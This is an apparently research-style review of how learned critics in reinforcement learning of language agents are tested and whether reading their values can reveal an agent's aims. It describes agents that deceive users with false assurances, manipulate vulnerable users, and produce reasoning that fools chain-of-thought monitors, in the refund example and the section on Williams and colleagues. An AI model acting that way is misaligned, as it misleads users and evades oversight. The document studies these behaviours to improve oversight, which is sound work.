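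The result still depends on which goals are on the list. For example, a list of ten kinds of exchange would make the state after the exchange look powerful. Goals of the form "reach this outcome" also leave out reward functions that trade several outcomes against each other. If nobody in the recordings pursued an outcome, the critic's value for it is a guess.

A single critic can provide the numbers for Ward and colleagues' test of intention if someone edits the history. To guarantee that the agent has the information it asked for, one could add a sentence in which the user volunteers it, then use the critic to estimate the value of answering immediately. If that value is at least as high as the original value of asking, this suggests that asking was a means of getting the information. But the conclusion applies to the agent only if its policy chooses actions according to the critic's values.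 A policy trained with a different extraction rule, or one that has drifted since training, may choose actions on some other basis.

The edit can also distort the critic's estimate. Users who volunteer information may be more cooperative than average, so the estimate may rise because the sentence is associated with cooperative users. Ward and colleagues' test requires the value of the information when the user stays the same.

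Identifying an instrumental control incentive requires still more information. In the clarifying-question example, the action values differ by 0.284. This difference combines the gain from the information with the losses from delay and from users who leave, and an ordinary critic doesn't divide it among the paths in the causal diagram.

A goal-conditioned critic can estimate one step of a path at a time. It might give a probability of 0.8 that asking leads to the informed state, and a value of 0.9 for that state. Multiplying these by the discount gives 0.684, the full value of asking. For flattery, the critic combines a probability of 1 that the user says thanks with a value of 0.9 after a thank-you. The undiscounted product is 0.9, but the true value is 0.6. Adding goals to the critic's input doesn't correct this error. The critic must be trained on conversations in which the agent itself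 prompted the thanks, including how they ended.

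## How accurately learned critics value intermediate states

The exact value of a state is the average return the agent would earn by continuing from it many times. If the agent can be put back in that state, researchers can check a critic's estimate by having the agent finish the task many times from there and averaging the returns of these attempts, called rollouts.

### Three ways to test a critic

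Comparing the critic's estimates with the rollout averages shows whether its values are too high or too low. A ranking test checks whether the critic gives the highest score to the best of several possible actions in one state. It can expose a critic that separates good conversations from bad ones but can't help choose the next message. A generalisation test repeats either measurement on states unlike the training data. It can expose memorisation and errors like the one in the flattery example, where the critic was right about recorded thank-yous but wrong about the ones the agent had prompted.

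A critic can agree closely with the rollouts and still rank actions badly. Suppose a support agent has three possible replies:

| Reply | Rollout average | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the order number | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Apologise | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Offer a refund | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Critic A's estimates are never off by more than 0.04, but they rank the replies in reverse order. Critic B's estimates are always 0.30 too low, but they rank the replies correctly. Critic A is therefore better for forecasting whether the conversation will succeed, and critic B for choosing a reply.

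Ranking tests also need more rollouts. With a reward of 1 or 0, an average over 256 rollouts has a standard error of up to 0.03, which is as large as the gap between neighbouring replies in the table. Separating two neighbouring replies by two standard errors would take more than 2,000 rollouts per reply.

### Value networks in mathematical reasoning

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO critics while training 1.1- and 7-billion-parameter models to solve maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For each step of a solution, they took the average reward of 256 rollouts as the true value.

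On the MATH dataset, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's critic estimates that fell within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65%. The critic often rated nearly hopeless states as good ones, and vice versa. The usual measure, explained variance, did not reveal these errors. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 for the critics, which would normally suggest they were accurate.

These results are compatible because explained variance compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4, an explained variance of 0.8 still leaves a typical error of about 0.18.

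The ranking test compared five possible next steps sampled from the same state. Guessing would find the best one 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that rate for most of training. The test is hard because most steps barely change the probability of a correct answer, so the candidates are often nearly tied. But averaging a few rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy, so the critic was missing differences that a better estimate could detect.

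The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the rollout estimates became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised early steps, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a step's familiarity changes with its position.

The paper's own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with the average of nine rollouts from each step and otherwise keeps PPO's settings. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine rollouts cannot be that close to a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Most states in this test must therefore have been close to certain success or certain failure.

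VinePPO's training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and about twice as long with the larger one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. Only the value estimates differed, so this is strong evidence that the critic's errors were limiting PPO's performance. These results are for 2024 critics, and later methods train critics differently.

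### Why values fail over long responses

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they receive a reward. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that ordinary PPO made such a model's responses much shorter and its answers worse. They traced the problem to two errors in the critic's value estimates.

One error comes from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to grade only finished responses. It tends to give unfinished text a low score, so the value climbs as the response gets longer, even if the text adds nothing. Suppose the value rises by 0.01 with every token. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of an early token adds up these increases:

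0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) ≈ 0.20

A token near the end has fewer increases left to add, so its advantage is smaller. PPO therefore favours early tokens for no good reason, and the researchers blame this bias for the shorter responses.

The other error arises because λ = 0.95 shrinks the final reward almost to nothing over many tokens. The critic's targets for early tokens then consist almost entirely of its own later estimates. Li and colleagues also found this shrinkage in token-level PPO.

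To correct the starting values, Yuan and colleagues pretrain the critic on the returns of a fixed policy before the policy starts learning. To preserve the reward signal, they set λ to 1 for the critic's targets, which makes this Monte Carlo regression, and keep a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They call the combination VC-PPO. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added five more changes, including a λ that rises with the length of the response. Both groups trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and report these scores on AIME, a mathematics competition:

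| Training method | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

How a critic is trained can therefore determine whether using it is better or worse than using none. But more pretraining isn't always better. In the VC-PPO experiments, critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps led to scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 at the same point in later training. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining caused overfitting.

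Neither paper compares the corrected values with fresh rollouts. Yuan and colleagues plot values and advantages by token position, which shows the bias towards early tokens but can't show whether the critic now assigns higher values to good steps.

### Small critics and agreement between critics

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, report that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved a policy with 8 billion, although they describe the critic's values as often inaccurate. It did less well than a critic as large as the policy. In their experiments, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could guide the 8-billion-parameter policy but not one with 14 billion.

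Averaging the estimates of two small critics hardly helped at first, because the critics started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same data and gave nearly identical estimates. Training each critic on a different half of the responses to every problem made their estimates differ enough for averaging to help. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could then guide a 14-billion-parameter policy. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the policy scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO.

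Liu and colleagues also use disagreement between the critics as a training signal. When training reused each sample four times, the policy scored about 6 points higher if they ignored the advantages in the 20% of states where the critics agreed most. They interpret agreement as a sign that the policy has little left to learn from a state.

However, critics can agree without being accurate. The two identical-looking critics agreed almost perfectly because they shared everything, including their errors. The paper's main evidence is the policy's maths score, as it was for VETTA's two-block critic. This shows that small critics can be useful, but not that their values are accurate.

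### Critics for web, tool-use and coding agents

Results from mathematics may not hold for agents, because an agent's next state also depends on a website, a tool or another person. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train a critic to score each of an agent's actions by its expected future success. They also train it on how much that score changes from one action to the next, so that it learns to recognize progress.

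In a deterministic environment such as WebShop, the change in value from one state to the next is the advantage of the latest action, because the value of the next state equals the value of the action that led to it. In a conversation, the change also depends on how the other speaker happens to reply, since a friendly reply raises the next score.

AgentPRM learns from temporal-difference targets. Xi and colleagues contrast these with an older way of labelling actions, which runs several rollouts after an action and labels it 1 if any of them succeeds. Those labels can overstate the expected return. If an action leads to success 30% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 94% of the time, so a critic that fitted the labels perfectly would output 0.94 instead of 0.3.

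The researchers tested their critic by letting it guide a search. At each step the agent proposes several actions for every partial episode it has kept, and the search keeps the highest-scoring results. These are WebShop scores with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Model that guides the search | 2 kept, 2 proposals each | 4 kept, 4 each | 8 kept, 8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome of whole episodes | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
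| Predicts future success only | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

A wider search offers more good actions, but it also gives the critic more chances to pick one it overrates. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the whole-episode predictor's score fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search widened, while AgentPRM's rose from 30.5 to 62.5. One likely reason is that the whole-episode predictor was trained on finished episodes but was scoring unfinished ones. The results are good indirect evidence that AgentPRM ranks actions usefully. They don't show whether its values are the right size, since the search would make the same choices if every score were halved.

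In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a critic to train agents that write code or solve maths problems with Python. Their method, SAO, trains on a single attempt per task as soon as it finishes, whereas GRPO has to wait for a group of attempts. The researchers say SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so learned critics are in use well beyond small research models.

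SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update. After about 400 training steps, the critic's explained variance was clearly higher than that of a critic updated only once. The policy also scored higher, reaching 97.3% instead of 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% instead of 69.8% on the harder BeyondAIME. Large-scale pretraining of the critic mattered too, and a follow-up paper, *Li²SAO* (2026), also reports that poor initial values are a major bottleneck.

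Hou and colleagues measure explained variance against the return of each episode:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Adding 0.3 to every estimate wouldn't change the explained variance. The measure also combines different tasks. Suppose the agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that recognises the kind of task and outputs 0.9 or 0.1 at every step has an explained variance of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, but it gives no information about any individual step.

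The SAO paper also compares token-level values with two ways of computing one value per turn. After 400 steps, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 and the better turn-level version scored 87.3%. Li and colleagues found the opposite for WebShop and Sokoban. A turn in SAO's maths tasks can contain a long chain of reasoning, so estimating values within the turn may help more there.

Another experiment tested how SAO adapts when the reward changes. The researchers first rewarded a cute writing style, then switched to two other styles in turn. SAO recovered faster after each switch than a version that replaced the critic with the average of the last 128 rewards. This shows that the critic can relearn quickly, but it doesn't show that the critic's old values remained accurate after a switch.

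Other agent studies check values more directly, but against different measures. Hong and colleagues compared NLAC's critiques with the returns of held-out customer-service episodes, and Digi-Q compared advantages with human judgements of actions. Unlike the VinePPO test, neither these checks nor SAO's explained variance involves running the agent repeatedly from the same intermediate state.

### Why rollouts are harder for agents

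In a maths problem, restarting from an intermediate state only requires giving the model its partial solution again. For an agent, someone also has to return the shopping basket, the database or the customer to its earlier state. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit in language-model training, Zhang (2026) argues that critics remain proxies until researchers calibrate them against suitable continuations. Zhang also recommends repeating nominally identical restarts to measure how much their results vary.

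Recorded text alone can't always replace a restart. Zhang proves that hidden information can make it impossible to tell whether an action helps or hurts. For example, suppose half of a shop's callers are angry, but the transcripts don't show their anger. Staff offer refunds only to the angry callers, and every call succeeds. The transcripts then can't show whether offering a refund helps or hurts.

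If the angry callers would have hung up without a refund and the calm ones would have been satisfied either way, offering a refund would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. If the angry callers would have been satisfied anyway and the calm ones would have found the offer suspicious and hung up, it would lower the rate by 50 points. The transcripts are the same in both cases, so a critic could predict held-out calls perfectly and still be wrong about whether refunds help or hurt. The shop could find the average effect by offering refunds at random, so that the mix of angry and calm callers would be about the same with and without an offer.

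### A useful baseline can be a poor estimate

A critic with inaccurate values can still improve training if the policy uses them only as a baseline. With γ = λ = 1, PPO's advantage is the actual return minus V(s). The subtraction has no effect on the expected policy gradient, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

E[V(s) · ∇log π(a | s)] = V(s) · ∇Σ π(a | s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0

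In the return-or-exchange example, the agent reports both savings half the time, for an average return of 0.8, and processes the exchange the other half, for a return of 0. Suppose one parameter controls this choice, and the gradient of log π with respect to it is +0.5 for reporting and −0.5 for the exchange.

| Baseline | Average update after reporting | Update after exchange | Overall average |
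|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, the exact value | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | −0.5 × −0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5, a wildly wrong value | 0.5 × −4.2 = −2.1 | −0.5 × −5 = 2.5 | 0.2 |

Both baselines favour reporting equally on average. The wrong one makes individual updates much noisier, so training needs more episodes. (PPO's clipping makes the cancellation approximate.)

The cancellation fails when the critic also evaluates what happens after the action. With λ = 0, the critic's value for the next state replaces the rest of the return. If the critic gives 0.3 to the state after reporting and 0.5 to the state after the exchange, the average update becomes 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.05. Training then makes the better action less likely, and collecting more episodes won't help unless they also correct the critic.

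Yuan and colleagues' claim that any value function can be used in the policy gradient without adding bias is true only for λ = 1. Their derivation correctly removes the baseline, but when λ is below 1, the returns still contain the critic's estimates of later states.

In their experiments, lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.99 raised the AIME score from 29.4 to 41.9, even though it let the critic's errors bias the advantages. The reduction in noise evidently outweighed the added bias, which suggests that the pretrained critic's values were at least roughly right.

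Reranking passes errors on even more directly, because no actual return enters the choice to correct an overrated message.

### What task success shows about the values

When an agent does better with a critic, what that implies about the critic's values depends on how the agent used them. If the critic served only as a baseline, the improvement shows that it reduced noise in training, which it can do just by telling easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't rank two messages. If the agent used the critic to rerank actions, the improvement is evidence that the critic can rank the actions the policy proposed, but not that it can rank other actions or that a value of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success.

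Even a comparison with a simpler baseline can be hard to interpret. When Hou and colleagues replaced SAO's critic with the average of each problem's last eight rewards, the AIME 2025 score fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. The critic may have helped by distinguishing good steps from bad ones. But an average of eight rewards is noisy, and some of those rewards came from older versions of the policy, so a better estimate of each problem's difficulty might have recovered part of the drop.

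Poor results are just as ambiguous, since Digi-Q's critic led to very different success rates under different extraction rules.

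## What reading a critic reveals about what an agent is pursuing

A critic's values can reveal an agent's aims only if they have some connection with what the agent does. That connection depends on the critic's role once the agent is running:

| Method | What the critic does while the agent runs | What an inspection would examine |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Adjusts the probability of every token | Part of the process that chooses the words (the rest is the language model it adjusts) |
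| CHAI | Scores 25 candidate replies, from which the system samples one | The choice among candidates, but not how the language model came up with them |
| PNLC | Scores possible outcomes, which GPT-4 reads before it revises its plan | Advice that GPT-4 may ignore |
| ArCHer, Digi-Q, VETTA | Nothing, because it only serves to train the policy | The signal that shaped the agent, not the agent itself |
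| GRPO | Nothing, because there is no critic | Nothing, unless someone trains a critic on the agent's episodes afterwards |

For ILQL, an inspector can calculate how much the critic contributes to a choice. The log-odds between two possible tokens a and b are

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = log [π_β(a | s) / π_β(b | s)] + β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

where the first term comes from the behaviour model and the second from the critic. Suppose the behaviour model gives a a probability of 0.4 and b a probability of 0.6, and β is 4. If a's action value is higher by 0.4, the behaviour model contributes −0.41 and the critic +1.6, so the critic decides the matter. If a's action value is higher by only 0.05, the critic contributes +0.2 and the agent still favours b, out of habit.

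A critic's values are much less closely tied to what the agent pursues when the critic is used only to train the policy. Chen and colleagues describe no use for VETTA's critic outside training, and Digi-Q's single critic led to very different policies under different extraction rules. A developer can still save such a critic and read it later as a record of what training encouraged. A critic trained afterwards on a GRPO agent's episodes estimates how well the agent does from each state, but it isn't a record of what training encouraged because it had no influence on what the agent learned.

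### How an inspection would work

Anyone reading a critic first has to know which reward, discount and policy its values refer to. VETTA's critic, for example, outputs two values before each response, one for turns with a discount of 0.95 and one for tokens with no discount. If the agent has an 80% chance of earning a reward of 1 five turns later, the true values are 0.62 and 0.80.

The inspection could then proceed as follows:

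1. Plot the critic's values along the dialogue.
2. Find the turns where the value jumps. A critic that estimates Q can score the agent's message before the other person replies, which separates the effect of the message from the effect of the reply.
3. Change one feature of the conversation, such as the result of a tool call, and score it again.
4. Score other messages that the agent could have sent.
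5. Compare the scores with the policy's own probabilities for those messages, and with the average result of many rollouts from the same point.

In the invented log below, a customer asks about a refund, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the customer rates the conversation as good at the end. The reward is not discounted, so each value is an estimate of the chance of a good rating.

| Point in the invented conversation | Value |
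|---|---|
| The customer asks whether the refund will arrive by Friday | 0.55 |
| The refund tool returns an error that only the agent sees | 0.40 |
| The agent says the refund has gone through and will arrive on Thursday | 0.71 |
| The customer thanks the agent | 0.73 |

The largest jump is from 0.40 to 0.71. The 0.71 is the action value of the message itself, so a friendly reply can't explain the increase.

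If the inspector removes the false assurance from the log and leaves the rest of the message, the score is 0.42. If the inspector instead keeps the assurance and makes it true by changing the tool's error to a success, the score is 0.72. The critic's estimate therefore depends on whether the agent reassures the customer, and hardly at all on whether the assurance is true.

Next, the inspector scores two alternatives and looks up how often the policy would send each message:

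| Message | Critic's score | Policy's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the false assurance | 0.71 | 20% |
| Promises to look into the problem | 0.36 | 30% |
| Admits that the refund failed | 0.30 | 50% |

The critic gives its lowest score to the policy's most likely message, so the critic and the agent rank the messages differently. But training on these values would push the agent towards the false assurance (advantage +0.31) and away from the admission (advantage −0.10).

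Suppose 70 of 100 rollouts after the false assurance end with a good rating. The critic is then unlikely to be wrong in the way it would be if, for instance, it had learned from staff who gave such assurances only when refunds had gone through. But the rollouts can't rule out a fault in the customer simulator, which may never have simulated a customer who checks their account.

Even if the estimate is right for real customers, the reading leaves open at least three explanations of the agent's behaviour:

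- The agent gives the false assurance as a means to a good rating.
- The agent imitates staff who told nearly every customer that the refund was on its way, and it would do the same whatever the ratings were.
- The agent misread the error and treated the refund as successful.

The critic's score is 0.71 under each of these explanations, so only tests of the policy can distinguish them. If the agent gives the assurance 90% of the time after a successful refund and 20% of the time after an error, it is at least responding to the error. If an earlier version of the agent gave the false assurance only 2% of the time, training probably made it more common. Training could still have produced a habit that earns good ratings rather than anything like a plan to deceive. To apply Ward and colleagues' test of intention, we would check whether the agent still gives the assurance when a good rating is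 guaranteed.

### What values could show before outcomes do

If training makes the invented agent give the false assurance every time, its share of good ratings in this situation rises from 40% to 71%. A developer who watches only the ratings sees an improvement, but one who reads the critic's scores alongside the messages can see that it comes from the false assurance.

The warning can also come early. If the agent gives the false assurance in only 1% of such conversations, someone who reads 50 of them has a 60% chance of missing it. A critic can score the message even if the agent hasn't sent it, but the score may be little better than a guess if the message is rare in the critic's training data.

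Inspecting a critic could also reveal a subgoal that is useful in training but harmful later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in a maze game that rewards it for using keys to open chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Training results would not have revealed this problem, but an inspector could have added spare keys to a state and checked whether collecting another key raised the critic's value. The paper doesn't report the critic's values for this game, so we don't know whether this check would have worked.

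### When the actor and the critic learn different things

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates this behaviour.

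Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the actor and the critic seemed to have made the same mistake. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's value was highest just before it. The actor had learned to move right, even when that took it past the wall the critic had learned to value.

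This is direct evidence that a critic can mislead someone about what an agent will do, since a person who read only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. But the critic's values were also a correct warning, because they showed that it had not learned in training that the coin mattered.

Strange values in a critic show that something went wrong in training, but we can't conclude from sensible values that the agent has learned the same thing. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

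Comparing the critic with the policy's choices can expose such a mismatch, but only in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. In the training levels, moving right and moving to the wall are the same thing. The researchers found the difference by making the wall permeable, and someone inspecting a dialogue agent would need an equally well-chosen edit. The problem is smaller for ILQL and CHAI because their critics influence every choice.

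### Many rewards behind one set of values

An inspector might try to infer the reward from the critic's values, but many rewards can fit the same values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an exact action-value function determines the reward except for one kind of change, called S′-redistribution. Under this change, the reward R(s, a, s′) may vary with the next state s′ in any way that leaves its average over the possible next states the same.

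Suppose 70% of customers react to a message with relief and 30% with annoyance. A reward of 0 for both reactions gives the same action values as a reward of +0.3 for relief and −0.7 for annoyance, because 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. This ambiguity is harmless as long as customers react the same way. If the share who react with relief rises to 90%, the second reward averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2, while the first still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the environment's responses change, one can pick any new average and find a reward that produces it and still fits the old values.

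Advantages reveal less about the reward than action values do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that they also leave potential shaping open, which means adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state that is zero once the episode is over. In the refund example, the agent earns 1 for a good rating at the end. Another agent might instead earn the change in the expected rating at every step, so that the false assurance immediately earns it 0.31 on average. The two agents have identical advantages. An inspector who sees only advantages therefore can't tell whether the reward pays for the customer's reassurance itself or only for the rating that follows. Exact action values would settle this, because the expected reward for an action is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

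Values are better evidence about the reward than behaviour is. Skalse and colleagues show that even knowing the optimal policy exactly isn't enough to distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal. But their results apply to exact values in a finite environment that the agent observes fully. A learned critic only estimates values, and the difference between two estimates includes the errors of both. If each estimate can be off by 0.05, the difference can be off by 0.1, which could hide a reward of 0.02.

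In most projects, the developers know the training reward because they wrote it. They may not know its consequences, such as the reward an agent can gain by giving a false assurance, or what the policy has learned from it. They wouldn't learn either of these things by recovering the reward from the critic.

### Judges and plausible reasons

A critic trained on a judge model's verdicts, as in DigiRL, learns the judge's mistakes, such as accepting a confident claim of success for an unfinished task. Inspecting the critic can reveal this fault as a jump in value at a turn where nothing useful happened, but only if someone notices that the task hasn't advanced. Rollouts scored by the same judge won't help, because they will confirm the high value. The inspector needs a separate measure, such as whether a refund appears in the shop's database.

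Verbal critics raise a different problem, because they can give plausible reasons that didn't determine the score or the agent's decision. Hong and colleagues claim that PNLC's verbal values are much more interpretable than single numbers. A sentence is easier to understand than a score, but PNLC's words and scores come from different models, so the words don't explain how the critic computed its scores. They also don't show why GPT-4 changed its plan after receiving them.

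An inspector can change the feedback to test whether the critic's stated concern caused the agent's choice. In the donation example, GPT-4 switched from the charity's accomplishments to its financial reports after reading that the donor would probably remain unconvinced. If it makes the same switch when the feedback predicts an enthusiastic donor, the stated concern was not the reason. This test works because GPT-4 reads the critic's output while the agent runs. It can't be applied in the same way to NLAC, whose trained policy acts without reading critiques.

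### Reading values inside the actor

Some of these difficulties arise because the critic and the actor are separate networks. An alternative is to estimate the value from the actor's activations with a probe, a small model trained to make predictions from a larger model's activations. Choi, Ahn and colleagues do this in a training method called POISE (*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, 2026).

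The probe is a linear regression that predicts the actor's expected reward on a prompt. Its inputs are the actor's averaged activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the actor was about its tokens. The training target for each attempt is the reward from other attempts at the same prompt, so the probe learns how well the actor usually does on that prompt rather than whether this particular answer is correct.

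POISE then uses the prediction as a baseline for training the actor. The actor makes two independent attempts at each prompt, and the baseline for one attempt comes from the activations of the other. This avoids the bias that arises when a baseline depends on the response it evaluates. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 50.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. A version that took the baseline from the same attempt scored 40.7, and PPO with a separate critic as large as the actor scored 49.3.

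Choi and colleagues also tested the probe's predictions on mathematics, coding, tool calling and instruction following, with actors of up to 120 billion parameters. The probe was competitive with a separate critic of the actor's size and often more accurate, but unlike the critic, it received information about the actor's attempt. The probe's accuracy remained stable as the actor changed during training.

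The main benefit for an inspector is being able to probe an agent that never had a critic, including one trained with GRPO. The probe also shows that the actor's activations contain information about likely success, but that information may not affect what the actor does. The invented refund agent's activations could predict a good rating even if the agent chooses its words for another reason.

POISE also gives one estimate per prompt, which mostly reflects how difficult the task is for the actor. It can't show whether the agent's prospects improved when it gave a false assurance. Choi and colleagues suggest that future work track the value from turn to turn in agent tasks, and they leave open whether the method works with rewards from judge models.

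*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to finding values for intermediate states. It reports that a small set of "value neurons" predicts the expected value of the current state and that "dopamine neurons", also named by analogy with neuroscience, predict the TD error at each reasoning step. The researchers also intervened on the value neurons to establish that they are specific to reward, which is stronger evidence than prediction alone. If similar neurons in the refund agent responded strongly to the false assurance, and suppressing them made the agent less likely to give it, that would be evidence about the actor itself, which a separate critic's score of 0.71 can't provide.

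### Manipulation learned from user ratings

The invented refund log resembles an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one environment, a user asks the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the agent negatively if it mentioned the error, and the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

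The training method, a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns directly from the ratings, and the paper describes no critic, so we can only conjecture what one would have shown. An accurate critic trained on the same ratings should have scored the lie above the admission. The agent behaved well almost all the time at first and learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, so someone who compared the critic's scores for the two messages at the start could have found the fault in the reward before the lie became common.

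Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the lying by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o mini often failed to recognise this subtler behaviour. A plot of values might have shown this strange subgoal as a rise when the user lost interest in booking.

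In another environment, users told the agent about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. The agent learned to encourage users who would reward it for doing so and gave appropriate advice to the others, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An inspector who averaged advantages across all users could easily miss this behaviour. Suppose encouragement has an advantage of +0.5 with vulnerable users and −0.3 with everyone else. The average is 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.3 = −0.28, which suggests that the agent has learned not to encourage harmful urges.

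An inspector who thought to change the user's description from gullible to independent would see the difference. Williams and colleagues made nearly the same comparison without a critic. They gave the trained agent two almost identical conversations that differed in the user's character, and it encouraged only the vulnerable user. The agent also learned to target vulnerable users whose descriptions didn't say they were gullible, so an inspector might not know which feature to change.

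These agents were also hard to assess with other checks. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training. Agents given a hidden scratchpad to reason in almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues call this RL-induced motivated reasoning, and *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that it can fool monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Another signal would also be useful because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports, based largely on adversarial tests, that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's.

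The experiments by Williams and colleagues provide little evidence about values in long conversations, because the agent sent only one or two messages per conversation. Training on up to ten steps was too unstable to make the agent's behaviour noticeably more harmful. A critic in these environments would mainly have compared alternative messages, because there were hardly any intermediate states whose values could be plotted.

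### Tests with people

There seems to be no published test of whether reading a critic's values helps human overseers or a monitoring model identify what a language agent is pursuing.

The nearest evidence comes from games and simulated driving. A single Q-value doesn't show the costs and benefits behind a preference, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) uses reward decomposition, which gives each type of reward its own Q-value. If the refund agent's reward also included a penalty for false statements, its score of 0.71 might split into 0.81 for the expected rating and −0.10 for the expected penalty. An inspector could then see that the penalty was too small to outweigh the rating.

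*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested such explanations with agents that played Pac-Man or drove on a simulated highway. Participants judged which types of reward each agent preferred, such as eating normal pills or chasing ghosts. Seeing the decomposed values improved their judgements in both environments. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour did not improve them further overall, although on the highway it seemed to help when the agent's preferences were close. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used a similar task in two further studies. Participants saw four scenarios per agent, then predicted which of two types of reward it preferred.

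These studies are encouraging because participants had to infer what an agent preferred, not just rate how clear an explanation seemed. But the agents in the 2019 paper always take the action with the highest Q-value, so their Q-values are the basis of their choices, which isn't true of ArCHer, Digi-Q or VETTA. The games also had a short list of reward types that people could name, whereas most of the dialogue critics output a single number for a single reward.

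*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) shows what a test with language models could look like, although it evaluates a trained observer model rather than a critic. In 1,500 cases, the observer has to detect whether an assistant changes its ethical judgement to agree with the user. In another 40, it has to detect whether a proposed action in a coding task would game the tests. None of the evaluations resembles the observer's training data.

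A similar test of critics could use pairs of agents, one that has learned to give false assurances and one that hasn't. Some inspectors would see only the transcripts, some would also see the critic's values, and some would see values shuffled between turns. The test should include conversations in which the agent behaves well, so that inspectors have to predict false assurances before seeing any.
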